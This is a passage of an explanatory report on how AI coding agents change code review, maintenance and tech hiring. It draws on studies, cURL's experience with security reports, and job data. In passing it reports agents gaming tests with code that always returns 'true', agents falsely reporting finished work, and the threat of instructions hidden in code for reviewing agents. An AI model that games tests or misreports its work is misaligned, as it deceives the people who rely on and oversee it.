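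Part of that increase may come from the researchers sorting pull requests mainly by title. AI writes more regular titles than people do, so the researchers could classify 78% of AI-labelled pull requests but only 63% of the others. Among the pull requests they could classify, the AI-labelled ones were still 8 percentage points more likely to be fixes.

The extra fixes may also deal with old bugs. Most companies have a backlog of minor bugs that nobody has had time to fix, and a coding agent makes it easier to work through them. The researchers had no access to the company's bug tracker, so they couldn't tell old bugs from new ones. But developers did not open fixes disproportionately often soon after AI-authored changes, which makes it less likely that new code caused most of the increase. If the fixes mainly cleared the backlog, developers were doing more repair because AI had made old bugs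 easier to fix.

The number of fixes also doesn't show how much human time they took. By April 2026, about 90% of the company's pull requests carried its label for AI-authored work, so agents probably wrote most of the fixes. With 2.6 times as many fixes, developers would have spent less total time on repair only if the average fix took them less than about 38% (1 ÷ 2.6) of the time it used to.

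## What has AI-written code done to the work of open-source maintainers?

Maintainers of popular open-source projects receive more proposed changes than they did before coding agents spread, and they accept a smaller share of the changes that one-time contributors propose. One study suggests that experienced contributors also review more and write less, but the evidence for this is weaker than the study's headline figures imply. At the data-transfer tool cURL, whose founder has described the workload in detail, the biggest increase in work came from AI-assisted reports of real flaws in existing code, rather than from AI-generated debt.

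A shift toward review should be easy to see in open source, where almost anyone can submit a change and a few trusted maintainers, many of them unpaid, have to judge it. A company employs both the people who write and the people who review its code, so it can limit submissions or pay for more reviewers. In open source, the effort of writing a plausible change used to limit the number of submissions. AI removes much of that effort, but maintainers still have to judge what is submitted.

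Maintainers already dealt with many casual contributors, who made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but made less than 2% of the commits, according to earlier research cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026).

### Did core contributors write less and review more?

Xu and colleagues studied the first year of GitHub Copilot, which GitHub released as a limited preview in June 2021 and endorsed for Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Ruby and Go. They compared projects written mainly in those languages with projects in C, C#, C++, Java, PHP, R and Scala. They included only projects owned by Microsoft, because employees of Microsoft and GitHub were probably the preview's main users. They used monthly data from July 2020 to July 2022 on 2,755 repositories and, for a separate analysis, 1,699 contributors.

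Like the study of Cursor, this one used difference-in-differences, with projects in the other languages as the comparison group. Projects in the endorsed languages had 17.7% more added lines and 4.3% more pull requests than expected from the comparison group. For a given number of pull requests, rework rose by 2.4%. That increase became clear only about six months after the preview began, which would fit gradual adoption.

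Xu and colleagues also divided contributors into four equal groups by how many commits they had made before Copilot, and called the most active quarter core contributors. The table shows their estimates converted into percentages.

| Contributors | Commits | Pull requests | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +43.5% | +17.7% | +1.0% |
| Second quarter | +11.8% | +7.9% | +1.2% |
| Third quarter | −3.7% | +3.8% | −0.7% |
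| Most active quarter (core) | −19% | +6.7% | +6.5% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot helped occasional contributors submit more code, and that core contributors gave up some of their own coding to review it. The evidence for the extra reviewing is weak, because the estimated 6.5% increase in reviewing has a plausible range from a 1% fall to a 14% rise and so could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that core contributors reviewed code in about 5% more projects than before.

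The increase in reviews also seems too small to have taken up the time once spent on the missing commits. Before Copilot, the average core contributor made 976 commits and 166 reviews a year. Xu and colleagues estimate the change at about ten more reviews and 164 fewer commits a year. Core contributors also don't seem to have opened fewer pull requests, so some of them may have been putting the same work into fewer commits.

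The commit figures could also reflect how the study grouped people. It ranked them by their commits in the year before Copilot and then measured how their commits changed. People who have an unusually busy or quiet year tend to move back toward their usual level in the next one, whatever tools they use. This would produce the pattern in the table, where the change in commits drops steadily from the least active quarter to the most active. Comparing core contributors only with equally busy people who used the other languages would remove the effect, but the paper's equation has no term for this. The effect wouldn't explain a rise in reviewing, however.

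Xu and colleagues could not see who used Copilot, so their estimates would also include the effect of anything else that changed for Python and JavaScript projects but not for Java and C# ones. If many people in the Copilot group never used it, the effect on those who did may have been larger than the estimates. The least active contributors could include veteran engineers who rarely worked on these projects, as well as beginners.

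The paper's title names technical debt as the cause, and the study measures that debt by counting the commits people add to a pull request after submitting it. These commits are rework done before the code is accepted, so they may equally show that reviewers kept debt out of the project.

The study is also about a completion tool, in projects owned by a large company. It cannot show what agents have done to volunteers.

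### More submissions, and fewer accepted from newcomers

In a later study, *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) compare the flood of AI submissions to a denial-of-service attack, which overloads a server with requests. They collected pull requests and issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 294 widely used projects that welcome newcomers. They used activity in 2023 and 2024 to forecast activity in 2025, when coding agents spread, and compared the forecast with what happened.

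Pull requests were 6.8% above the forecast, and the share that projects merged was about 1% below it. For one-time contributors, the merged share was 18.18% below the forecast, a drop from roughly 50% to roughly 41%. They submitted 5.84% more pull requests, but projects merged about 13% fewer (1.058 × 0.818 ≈ 0.87).

But one-time contributors supplied little of the extra volume. Of the excess of about 520 pull requests a week across all 294 projects, about 497 came from people who had contributed more than once. The other 25 or so amount to one per project every twelve weeks. The dashboard software Kibana alone went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025, an increase equal to about a third of the excess.

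A few projects could be overwhelmed with submissions without it showing in these averages. Afroz and colleagues also read blogs, forum threads and a mailing list for people who mentor newcomers to open source. One mentor had received AI-generated screenshots of an interface that did not exist. Another wrote that several groups within the Python community were taking the year off because of burnout.

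The study has no comparison group, so the gap between forecast and reality includes the effects of everything else that changed in 2025. The researchers also could not see which submissions used AI. A lower merge rate could mean that one-time contributors sent worse code, or that maintainers became stricter with strangers. The overall merge rate fell by less than the rate for either group of contributors, and the slight change in the mix of contributors cannot explain this, so the estimates are too imprecise to interpret small differences. This imprecision matters less for the 18% fall because it is large.

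Projects that use AI themselves may have an easier time. *From Conversation to Contribution* found that pull requests did not take significantly longer to merge after open-source projects adopted AI. Participation broadened modestly, but a few people still did most of the reviewing. If the number of contributors grows and the number of reviewers doesn't, those few people will have more to read, even if each change is merged as quickly as before.

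### Who pays for an unexplained change?

Review work could also grow because each change takes longer to judge. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared review conversations about agents' code and human code in 300 projects, using data up to November 2025. Each conversation concerned one block of changed code. When a person began the review, conversations about agents' code contained 11.8% more comments than those about human code.

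The 11.8% increase amounts to about one extra comment in every five conversations, because conversations about human code averaged only 1.76 comments. The count also includes the agent's own replies, and agents kept the discussion going in about two-thirds of the cases, so reviewers may have written no more than they used to. The study identified agents by the account that opened the pull request, so code that a developer wrote with an agent and submitted from their own account counts as human.

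Reviewers' comments on human and agents' code differed more in content than in amount. Questions and other attempts to understand a change made up 31% of their opening comments on human code but only 17% on agents' code. Comments that proposed a change without asking a question or pointing out a weakness rose from 11.7% to 32.6%. Reviewers appear to give agents instructions where they would have asked a colleague for reasons. This could add to what Storey calls intent debt, since people are less likely to write down their reasons if nobody asks for them.

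Agents can also waste a reviewer's time in ways that people rarely do. Zhong and colleagues describe a 16-turn exchange in which an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request. When the reviewer asked where that pull request was, the agent replied that it could not create one.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues at the University of Saskatchewan surveyed reviewers about the burden of AI-authored pull requests. They received 239 usable responses from 31 countries, mostly by contacting people who had worked on open-source projects. Of the respondents, 78% said the number of pull requests needing review had increased since AI-authored ones became common, and 26% called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem.

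The survey then described changes that had passed their automated tests and asked how willing respondents would be to accept them without further explanation. The table gives the share who were likely or very likely to do so.

| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring that should not alter behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
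| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The gap is largest for restructuring code, where a reviewer has to trust the author's claim that nothing else has changed, because tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. Part of the gap comes from the survey's design, because the question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned human explanation. Rahman, Alam and colleagues therefore treat these differences as upper limits.

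A vague AI-generated description was the most common reason for postponing or skipping a review, chosen by 65% of respondents. Fifty-one percent chose very large changes that the author had not split up, and the same share chose missing tests. Forty-two percent required evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19% said they applied the same entry criteria regardless of who or what wrote the change.

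Rahman, Alam and colleagues use "reviewability debt" for the work that falls to reviewers when a change arrives without an explanation, evidence of testing or a responsible owner. It differs from technical debt because the reviewer does the extra work before the code enters the project, and because the code may be fine. A correct ten-line fix can take an hour to approve if the reviewer has to work out what problem it solves. The contributor has saved that hour. Even a maintainer who rejects the fix has to read enough of it to decide.

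The survey can't show how many hours this takes, and people annoyed by AI submissions may have been keener to answer. But of the 195 respondents who gave a substantive account of how their communication had changed, 60% said they now asked for evidence such as test results or logs, and 28% described moving from teaching the author to giving brisk instructions. Some respondents saw little difference when a trusted person took responsibility for the AI's work.

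### Fewer junk reports at cURL, but more real ones

Outsiders send open-source projects reports of security flaws as well as code. cURL's maintainers estimate that it has about thirty billion installations, in devices such as phones and cars. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and has worked on it full time since 2019, has written regularly about the reports it receives.

From April 2019 until the end of January 2026, cURL paid people who reported real vulnerabilities. The programme confirmed 87 and paid out more than $100,000. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, blames the closure on AI-generated junk, poorer reports from people, and reporters who exaggerated flaws instead of helping to fix them. More than 15% of reports in earlier years described real vulnerabilities, but fewer than 5% did from 2025 on, so the maintainers had to investigate more than twenty reports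 for each real one.

AI alone doesn't explain why cURL received so many junk reports. Reports to similar programmes, including those for Ruby, Node and Rails, did not increase meaningfully over the same year. Stenberg suspected that the reward money was a large part of the problem but could not say why cURL received more junk than others.

cURL had no such trouble with AI-written pull requests. About 200 automated jobs check each one, and the maintainers don't have to spend time on it until it passes. They had no equivalent way to screen a written claim that an attacker could exploit some part of the program, so a person had to investigate.

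Stenberg wrote in his *Daniel's week* email of 12 February 2026 that reports had become less frequent just after the payments stopped. From March, their number and quality both rose. Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that junk was no longer a problem by late April. The share of reports that were confirmed vulnerabilities had recovered to 15% or 16%, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and almost all showed signs of AI use. Another 43% or so of the year's reports described ordinary bugs, as Stenberg later noted, so well over half gave the maintainers something to fix.

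Ending the rewards may have discouraged some of the junk, but in etn.se's *New problem*, Stenberg attributes the better reports mainly to better AI tools. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same change.

Better reports meant more work for the maintainers. Suppose cURL received 100 reports over some period in 2025, and 5 described real vulnerabilities. At twice the volume and a 15.5% confirmation rate, it would receive 200 reports in an equal period in 2026 and have 31 real vulnerabilities to repair, about six times as many.

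By May, reports were coming in at four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, described spending almost every day on them. The team had to check each report and assess how serious the problem was. If the vulnerability was real, they also had to patch it, find the change that had introduced it, and publish an advisory. On one Thursday that month, 18 reports arrived within 24 hours, as many as in two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 18 May 2026. Stenberg was already used to 50-hour weeks and was now working more than ever.

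The project then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg (2026) says in *What the bliss taught us* that the maintainers used the time to review waiting pull requests, improve documentation and return to code they had been neglecting, as well as to rest. This is good evidence that security reports had been displacing other work, since that work resumed when the reports stopped.

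The feared rush of saved-up reports did not come in August. Seven arrived in the first week, and one described a real vulnerability, according to *Daniel's week* of 8 August 2026. But the maintainers still had 22 vulnerabilities to fix in cURL's 14 October release, Stenberg announced in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, his blog's archive. They had brought the release forward because one was rated high severity, the first since 2023.

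Nothing in these posts suggests that AI wrote the faulty code. AI made the flaws easier to find, as it did with the old ones in Firefox. A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes network traffic, commented under Stenberg's April post that some of the bugs reported there were more than ten years old. The developer expected fewer reports once that backlog was gone. The cURL case therefore shows AI moving experienced people into repair work, possibly for a limited time, but it doesn't show that AI-generated debt was the cause.

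### Rules for contributors

Most popular projects still seem to have no written policy on AI. According to Rahman, Alam and colleagues, Hora and Robbes found policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of those policies, 78% allow AI-assisted contributions, 74% require human involvement and 51% require contributors to disclose their use of AI.

Afroz and colleagues give examples of the conditions that projects place on AI-assisted contributions. The terminal program Ghostty requires contributors to disclose AI use and understand the code they submit, and it penalises low-effort AI work. The Linux kernel requires AI-assisted changes to have a person's sign-off and a tag that marks the assistance. Some projects go further and accept contributions only by invitation, or reject any pull request they did not ask for.

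In the same study, 229 open-source practitioners said how likely their projects were to adopt various measures. Most thought their projects were likely to adopt stricter automated checks (73%), close submissions with obvious warning signs, such as drastic rewrites, without reviewing them (71%), and make contributors show that they understood their code (67%). Fewer thought their projects were likely to require a verified identity or an endorsement from a trusted member (39%), or to share the sorting of submissions among more people (34%). The first two measures take little extra effort, whereas sharing the work requires more volunteers, whom many projects don't have.

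Requiring an explanation returns some of the work to the contributor, who is in the best position to explain the code. But the requirement depends on contributors' honesty, because a maintainer often can't tell whether AI wrote the code or the explanation. Projects with explicit AI policies have more disclosure and fuller discussion during review, according to a study by Chen and colleagues that Rahman, Alam and colleagues cite, but the fuller discussion also takes reviewers' time.

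Turning newcomers away saves more time immediately, but long-term contributors often start with a small first change. Afroz and colleagues warn that projects that do this may later run short of maintainers. Their data end in December 2025, too early to show whether this is happening. If it does happen, each remaining maintainer will have more to review and repair, even if the amount of AI-written code stops growing.

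## How much of the review and repair is done by AI?

Maintainers and company reviewers would have less extra work if AI checked and repaired AI-written code, and it now does some of both. AI tools comment on many proposed changes, and coding agents on one OpenAI team do routine clean-up that used to take engineers a fifth of their week. But agents often miss their own mistakes and judge each other's code poorly, so a person still has to check whether the software does what it should.

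### The case for ending human review

In *The End of Code Review* (June 2026), Martin Monperrus of KTH Royal Institute of Technology argued that agents should replace mandatory human review. He says review exists to find defects, enforce conventions, spread knowledge and keep a team aware of changes, and he thinks agents can do all of this more cheaply. A person usually reads only the changed lines, while an agent can read the whole file, its tests and its history, and can write and test a fix as well as suggest one.

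Monperrus also argues that having people review agents' code is a dead end. Reviewers approve the code without real scrutiny because it looks plausible and careful checking takes too long, and the review queue grows with the agents' output. Developers at large organisations already spend 10% to 15% of their hours on review.

In about two years, AI went from solving under 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real problems reported in Python projects, to solving over 70%. Some earlier studies found AI review comments comparable to those of trained reviewers. A 2015 Microsoft paper concluded that human review rarely catches deep logic errors.

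The Microsoft result weakens the case for human reviewers, but it doesn't show that agents would do better. SWE-bench is also an imperfect guide to how well agents review code. It measures whether an agent can write a fix that passes existing tests, but reviewers often have to judge code that no adequate test covers.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested how well AI reviews code. Ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, were given 2,180 finished pieces of code to accept or reject, half of them wrong. The models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven of them accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The other three were stricter, but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

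The test was hard because agents had already checked the wrong code and submitted it as finished, which removed the easiest mistakes. No human reviewers judged the same code, so people might have done no better. Still, the result is a problem for Monperrus's main safeguard against missed defects, requiring several independent agents to agree before a change goes in. Lenient reviewers could all approve a lot of wrong code, and adding a strict reviewer would block about half of the correct changes.

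Monperrus concedes that nobody has a complete defence against attackers who hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code. The proposal keeps people in charge of high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code and any change that an agent flags as uncertain. The last rule works only if agents can detect when a change is beyond their ability.

Spreading knowledge may be the hardest purpose of review to automate. An agent can explain every change in writing, but the explanations help the team only if somebody reads them. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues was reluctant to hand review to an agent because reviewing was the developer's main way of understanding what was happening in the product. Monperrus accepts that teams would lose some informal learning and suggests pair programming and mentoring to replace it.

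### What happens to AI review comments

Most AI review is less ambitious than Monperrus's proposal. For example, Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes a group of agents that examine a pull request in the context of the whole codebase. They comment on the lines where they find problems and label each problem by severity, but they can't approve or block the change.

Anthropic uses its Code Review tool on nearly all its own pull requests. The share that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. InfoQ (2026) reports that the tool reported problems in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines and 31% of those under 50, and that engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. These are Anthropic's figures for its own product. They don't show how many faults the tool missed, and engineers may not have checked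 every finding they left unmarked.

*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often developers on open-source projects acted on comments from four popular AI review tools built on early models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Depending on the tool, between 0.9% and 19.2% of the comments led to a change, compared with 60% of human comments in the same projects. Tools that commented on a particular block of code led to changes more often than those that reviewed whole files.

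Newer AI review tools had not closed the gap with human reviewers by November 2025. In the 300 projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. The adopted AI suggestions also increased code size and complexity more than the adopted human ones did, so AI review may itself add some technical debt.

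Developers may ignore an AI reviewer's comment because it is correct but trivial, or because ignoring a bot offends nobody, so a low adoption rate doesn't mean that the comments are wrong. AI reviewers also make many more suggestions than people do. At the adoption rates in Zhong and colleagues' data, 100 suggestions from an AI tool would lead to about 17 changes, and 20 suggestions from a person would lead to about 11. Developers would also have to read and dismiss about 83 of the tool's suggestions.

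Reviewers spend time checking AI comments. In Newman and colleagues' survey at a large company, 89% of those asked how they responded to AI comments said they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. In the same survey, 28% said AI feedback was difficult or slow to verify at least half the time, and 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time.

### Better reviews, but no lighter load

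In the survey, 78% of these reviewers nevertheless said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, while 4% said it had made them worse. Similarly, 68% said it had made their reviews faster, and 11% said slower. Yet people who used AI for review found it slightly harder to keep up with the volume.

This doesn't show that AI review adds to the load, because people with the longest queues have the most reason to try it. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day. If heavy loads lead people to use AI, its users will report more difficulty even when it helps them all.

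The survey also had almost no comparison group. Only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review, and 93% had seen a review bot comment on changes they were reviewing, so even people who never used AI themselves were working with its comments.

AI could also make each review faster without reducing the total time spent on review. If it cuts the time per review by 20% while the number of pull requests rises by 50%, reviewers will spend 20% more time overall (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2). An increase that large is plausible, given what happened at the company that ordered its engineers to double their output.

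The answers on quality and speed are opinions, and they came from a different group of respondents than the answers on volume. A company could test whether AI review saves time by giving it to randomly chosen reviewers, then comparing their hours and the faults they missed with those of reviewers who have similar queues but no AI review.

### Handing the clean-up to agents

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), an OpenAI post, describes a team where agents have taken over more of the work. Starting in late August 2025, three engineers, later seven, built an internal product without writing any code by hand. In five months, Codex produced about a million lines of code, and the team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. People could review these but didn't have to, because agents did almost all the reviewing.

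Codex copied the patterns it found in the project, including bad ones, so poor code spread. At first, the engineers spent every Friday, or 20% of their week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop", but this did not scale. They then wrote down their standards as rules, such as using shared code instead of writing a new helper function each time. Agents now regularly scan the project for violations and open pull requests to correct them. Lopopolo says most of these pull requests take less than a minute to review and can be merged automatically.

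For three engineers working eight-hour days, those Fridays added up to 24 hours a week, enough to check 1,440 clean-up changes at a minute each. The team therefore probably spends much less time on this kind of repair than it did, although Lopopolo doesn't say how much. The engineers also have new work designing the rules, automatic checks and documentation that the agents depend on.

The approach may not suit other teams. The product was an internal beta with hundreds of users, and OpenAI sells the agent that built it. The team merges changes with few checks because mistakes are easy to correct, but Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible where agents produce less. Lopopolo also doesn't know whether the software's structure will stay coherent over several years.

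StrongDM, which makes security software for controlling access to company systems, banned both human programming and human review. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) gives the review rule as "Code must not be reviewed by humans". At first, the company's AI agents passed narrow tests by writing code that always returned "true". StrongDM therefore began writing scenarios that describe a customer's task from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase. An AI model judges how often the software would satisfy the customer.

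The team also built working copies of services such as Slack and Jira, so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour without using the real ones. McCarthy gives no figures on failures, so it is unclear how well this replaces review.

*Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026), a critique from Stanford Law School, points out that an AI judge may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code. Keeping the scenarios hidden stops an agent from tailoring its code to them, but doesn't help if both models misunderstand what a customer wants. People at StrongDM still do oversight work by designing scenarios and monitoring the results.

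### Can agents look after their own code?

Agents that replace human maintainers have to make many changes in a row without breaking what already works. Models tested in the first half of 2026 often failed at this. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had agents recreate stretches of real development that averaged 71 commits. Most of the 20 models broke working code in more than three-quarters of the tasks. In *ChainSWE* (2026), agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when all the earlier bugs had been fixed correctly, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier fixes.

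Newer models do better. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models 280 sequences of 20 requests and checked the code with hidden tests after every request. On average, the finished program passed all the tests in 51% of attempts. The rate was 39% for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, and 67% for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September.

The same agents completed 95% of requests when they received them one at a time. Much of the drop can be explained by the number of requests alone. At a 95% success rate, an agent would get through 20 independent requests without a failure only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), close to the 39% of attempts in the experiment that had no failure at any point. The overall completion rate was higher because agents sometimes repaired earlier mistakes before the end.

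An unnoticed failure also made the next request about twice as likely to fail. But when the earlier code had passed every test, agents built on agent-written code almost as successfully as on human-written code, with an average difference of one percentage point.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, found a similar result on different tasks. Agents' completion rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own earlier changes than on the original developers' changes. The gap disappeared when the inherited code passed all earlier tests and the next task still needed doing. Pan and colleagues call the inherited failures a form of debt, but under the Dagstuhl definition they are faults. In this study, undetected faults did more harm than code that was hard to change.

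Pan and colleagues tested sequences of three changes, which may be too short for messy code to cause much trouble. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), agents' code became more repetitive and its complexity more concentrated, and both happened faster than in human projects. Better instructions improved the initial code but didn't stop the decline.

Agents can repair more of their mistakes when told that something is wrong. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, telling agents only that verification had failed and giving them one chance to fix the code raised the completion rate from 51% to 59%. Telling the agent which tests had failed was about as useful as rejecting its work three times without explanation. But with these repairs, agents also broke working features in more of the sequences.

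The person or system sending that message has to know that the code is wrong, and an agent's own report is unreliable. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on much larger jobs, such as building a working interpreter for the Lua programming language and updating it through several versions. Even Claude Opus 5.5 completed only 18.5% of its attempts. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that it had finished and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it named specific failures or missing features but stopped anyway, usually with plenty of time left.

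Agents often checked their work only against tests they had written themselves, so the tests repeated any misunderstanding of the task. Successful runs were more likely to use an independent check, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's. A team can automate this kind of check when it has a reliable original or an official test suite. For a new feature, someone first has to decide what the correct behaviour is.

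### Why some work stays with people

People still do some tasks because AI can't yet do them reliably. A reviewer may know that a customer depends on an odd feature, or that the team plans to remove a component next month. Agents can't use that knowledge if nobody has written it down. Among the reviewers Newman and colleagues surveyed, 32% said that AI feedback lacked such knowledge at least half the time. Better documentation would help, and better models may need less of it, so this part of the human workload could shrink quickly.

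Other tasks stay with people because teams want a person to be responsible for the result. Anthropic could let its review tool approve changes but leaves that decision to people. Newman and colleagues report that guidelines from Debian, a volunteer-run operating system project, and OWASP, a software security organisation, require human review of every pull request, citing security and human responsibility. Human responsibility would remain a reason for review even if models became more capable.

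Individual developers also differ in how much of the checking they do themselves. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) compares the published accounts of several prominent programmers. Armin Ronacher uses Codex for review but still reads every line and takes responsibility for how the software runs. Peter Steinberger reads little code but watches the agent, steps in when necessary and tests the product by hand.

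The law is a less clear-cut reason to keep human reviewers. Monperrus reserves regulated code for human approval because a named person must bear legal responsibility, but doesn't cite a law that requires someone to read each change. According to Stanford Law School's critique, product liability, professional licensing and contract warranties were not developed with unreviewed software in mind. If such software fails, it is unclear whether responsibility lies with the engineers who designed the process, the company that sold the product or the company that supplied the AI model. A company may therefore keep human reviewers to limit its legal risk, even where no law requires them.

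## Are employers hiring more people to repair and oversee software?

US employers are advertising more software jobs than in early 2025, but there is no clear sign that they are hiring a new group of people to check or repair AI-written code. The number of testers appears to have fallen, and security vacancies dropped by a quarter in 2026 even as vulnerability reports rose sharply. Most of the growth in developer vacancies is in senior roles, while companies are hiring fewer young people into occupations that AI could partly automate.

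These figures, together with what reviewers say about their work, suggest that employers are adding to the duties of existing senior staff more than they are creating new roles. They don't show that AI-generated technical debt is the cause.

### When the work changes but the job doesn't

Suppose a company has 100 developers who each spend 5 hours a week reviewing code, and AI raises that to 10 hours. The extra 500 hours a week equal the work of about twelve full-time reviewers, but the company has hired nobody and official statistics still show 100 developers.

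Those statistics couldn't show such a change, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* already lists maintenance and testing among a developer's normal duties. New hiring would be easier to see in specialist jobs. The table gives the latest official US figures, including those from the Bureau's *Information Security Analysts*.

| Occupation | Jobs, 2025 | Median pay, May 2025 | Projected growth, 2025–35 |
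|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,717,800 | $135,980 | 10% |
| Quality assurance analysts and testers | 187,600 | $104,300 | 6% |
| Information security analysts | 192,900 | $129,180 | 21% |

The number of software testers, who would be an obvious choice for companies that wanted specialists to check AI's output, seems to have fallen by 7% in a year. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* gives 201,700 testers for 2024. The size of the fall is uncertain because this figure and the previous year's come from separate rounds of projections. Testers' expected ten-year growth also fell from 10% to 6% in the newer round. Companies may still be doing more testing than before, since agents can write tests and developers can run them.

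O*NET OnLine's *Texas Employment Trends* lists 182,800 security analysts in 2024, and the number rose to 192,900 in 2025. The Bureau expects further growth because of more frequent attacks, the spread of AI, and online shopping. Besides looking for vulnerabilities, these analysts monitor networks and investigate breaches, so we can infer little about AI-written code from the increase.

These statistics have no separate category for reliability engineers, who keep software available and respond when it fails. The closest group in the vacancy data is systems engineers. The industry association CompTIA reported 34,454 US postings for them in July 2026, compared with 46,082 for software developers. But many systems engineers design or install systems and may never respond to an incident.

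### More developer vacancies, fewer in security

Job-posting data are more recent than the employment figures. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that US postings for software developers had risen almost 15% since Claude Code's launch in February 2025, while postings for all jobs had fallen 7%. Developer postings were still about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level.

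Senior roles supplied 71% of the increase in developer postings between May 2025 and May 2026. In the first quarter of 2026, they made up 69.3% of all developer postings, while entry-level roles made up only 4.5%, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). If both analyses define seniority the same way, senior roles grew at about the same rate as developer postings overall, so the 71% figure doesn't indicate a rush to hire experienced supervisors.

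The larger change came earlier and more slowly. Between 2019 and 2025, the senior share of tech postings rose by 9 percentage points, while the mid-level share fell by 7.7 points and the entry-level share fell by just over one point.

These shares depend heavily on definitions. Indeed classes a job as entry-level if it needs minimal experience, typically up to a year, and as senior if it needs advanced specialised knowledge. CompTIA counts the years of experience employers ask for, and found that they asked for three years or less in 20% of April postings across all tech jobs, according to Albany CEO's *New Tech Job Postings Hit Three-Year High* (2026).

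Between January and April 2026, CompTIA's count of active postings rose 42.7% for systems engineers and architects, 32.3% for developers and 23.2% for cybersecurity staff. Postings for people who build software therefore grew faster than postings for people who secure it. CompTIA (2026) reported in October that demand for tech workers had reached a three-year high.

Over a longer period, security vacancies fell. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counts 235,786 US postings from January to September, down 26.4% from the same months of 2025. CyberSN is a staffing firm and uses its own list of security roles. Its result and CompTIA's can both be right, because CompTIA compared April with January of the same year. The 2025 total was also unusually high, and the 2026 total was only about 4% below that of 2024.

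Even so, security vacancies did not rise in the year when the number of published vulnerabilities more than doubled. The extra work may have gone to existing security staff, to AI tools, or to developers and maintainers such as those at cURL, who had to write the fixes. Some of it may not have been done.

### Fewer young people hired

The best-known study of AI and young workers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP. The main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. The study divides occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do, and compares workers of different ages in each group.

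Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

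The shortfall came from less hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms instead of occupations. It uses résumé data to follow 65 million US workers at more than 280,000 firms from 2015 to 2025, and counts firms as AI adopters if they advertised for people to integrate generative AI into the business. The paper reports that junior employment fell sharply after adoption. In an early version, it was down about 10% after six quarters, relative to senior employment and to firms that had not adopted AI.

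This design compares companies that use AI with others, but companies choose when to adopt it. A company that advertises for an AI integrator may already be planning to reorganise and hire fewer juniors. Some companies that use AI may also never advertise such a job, so the study would count them in the comparison group.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) also finds falling employment among workers under 30 in occupations exposed to AI, with no rise in their unemployment, which suggests that fewer were entering those occupations. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear relationship between AI and overall employment.

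Companies would hire fewer junior developers if AI wrote the simple code and experienced developers checked it, but they would also do so if AI's code needed hardly any checking. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can learn from textbooks and supports knowledge that comes from experience. That would lead companies to favour senior staff even if AI created no technical debt.

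### Interest rates, over-hiring and tax rules

AI may not be the main reason for the fall in junior hiring. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and tech companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. From 2022, a tax rule known as Section 174 also stopped companies from deducting the full cost of software development in the year they paid for it.

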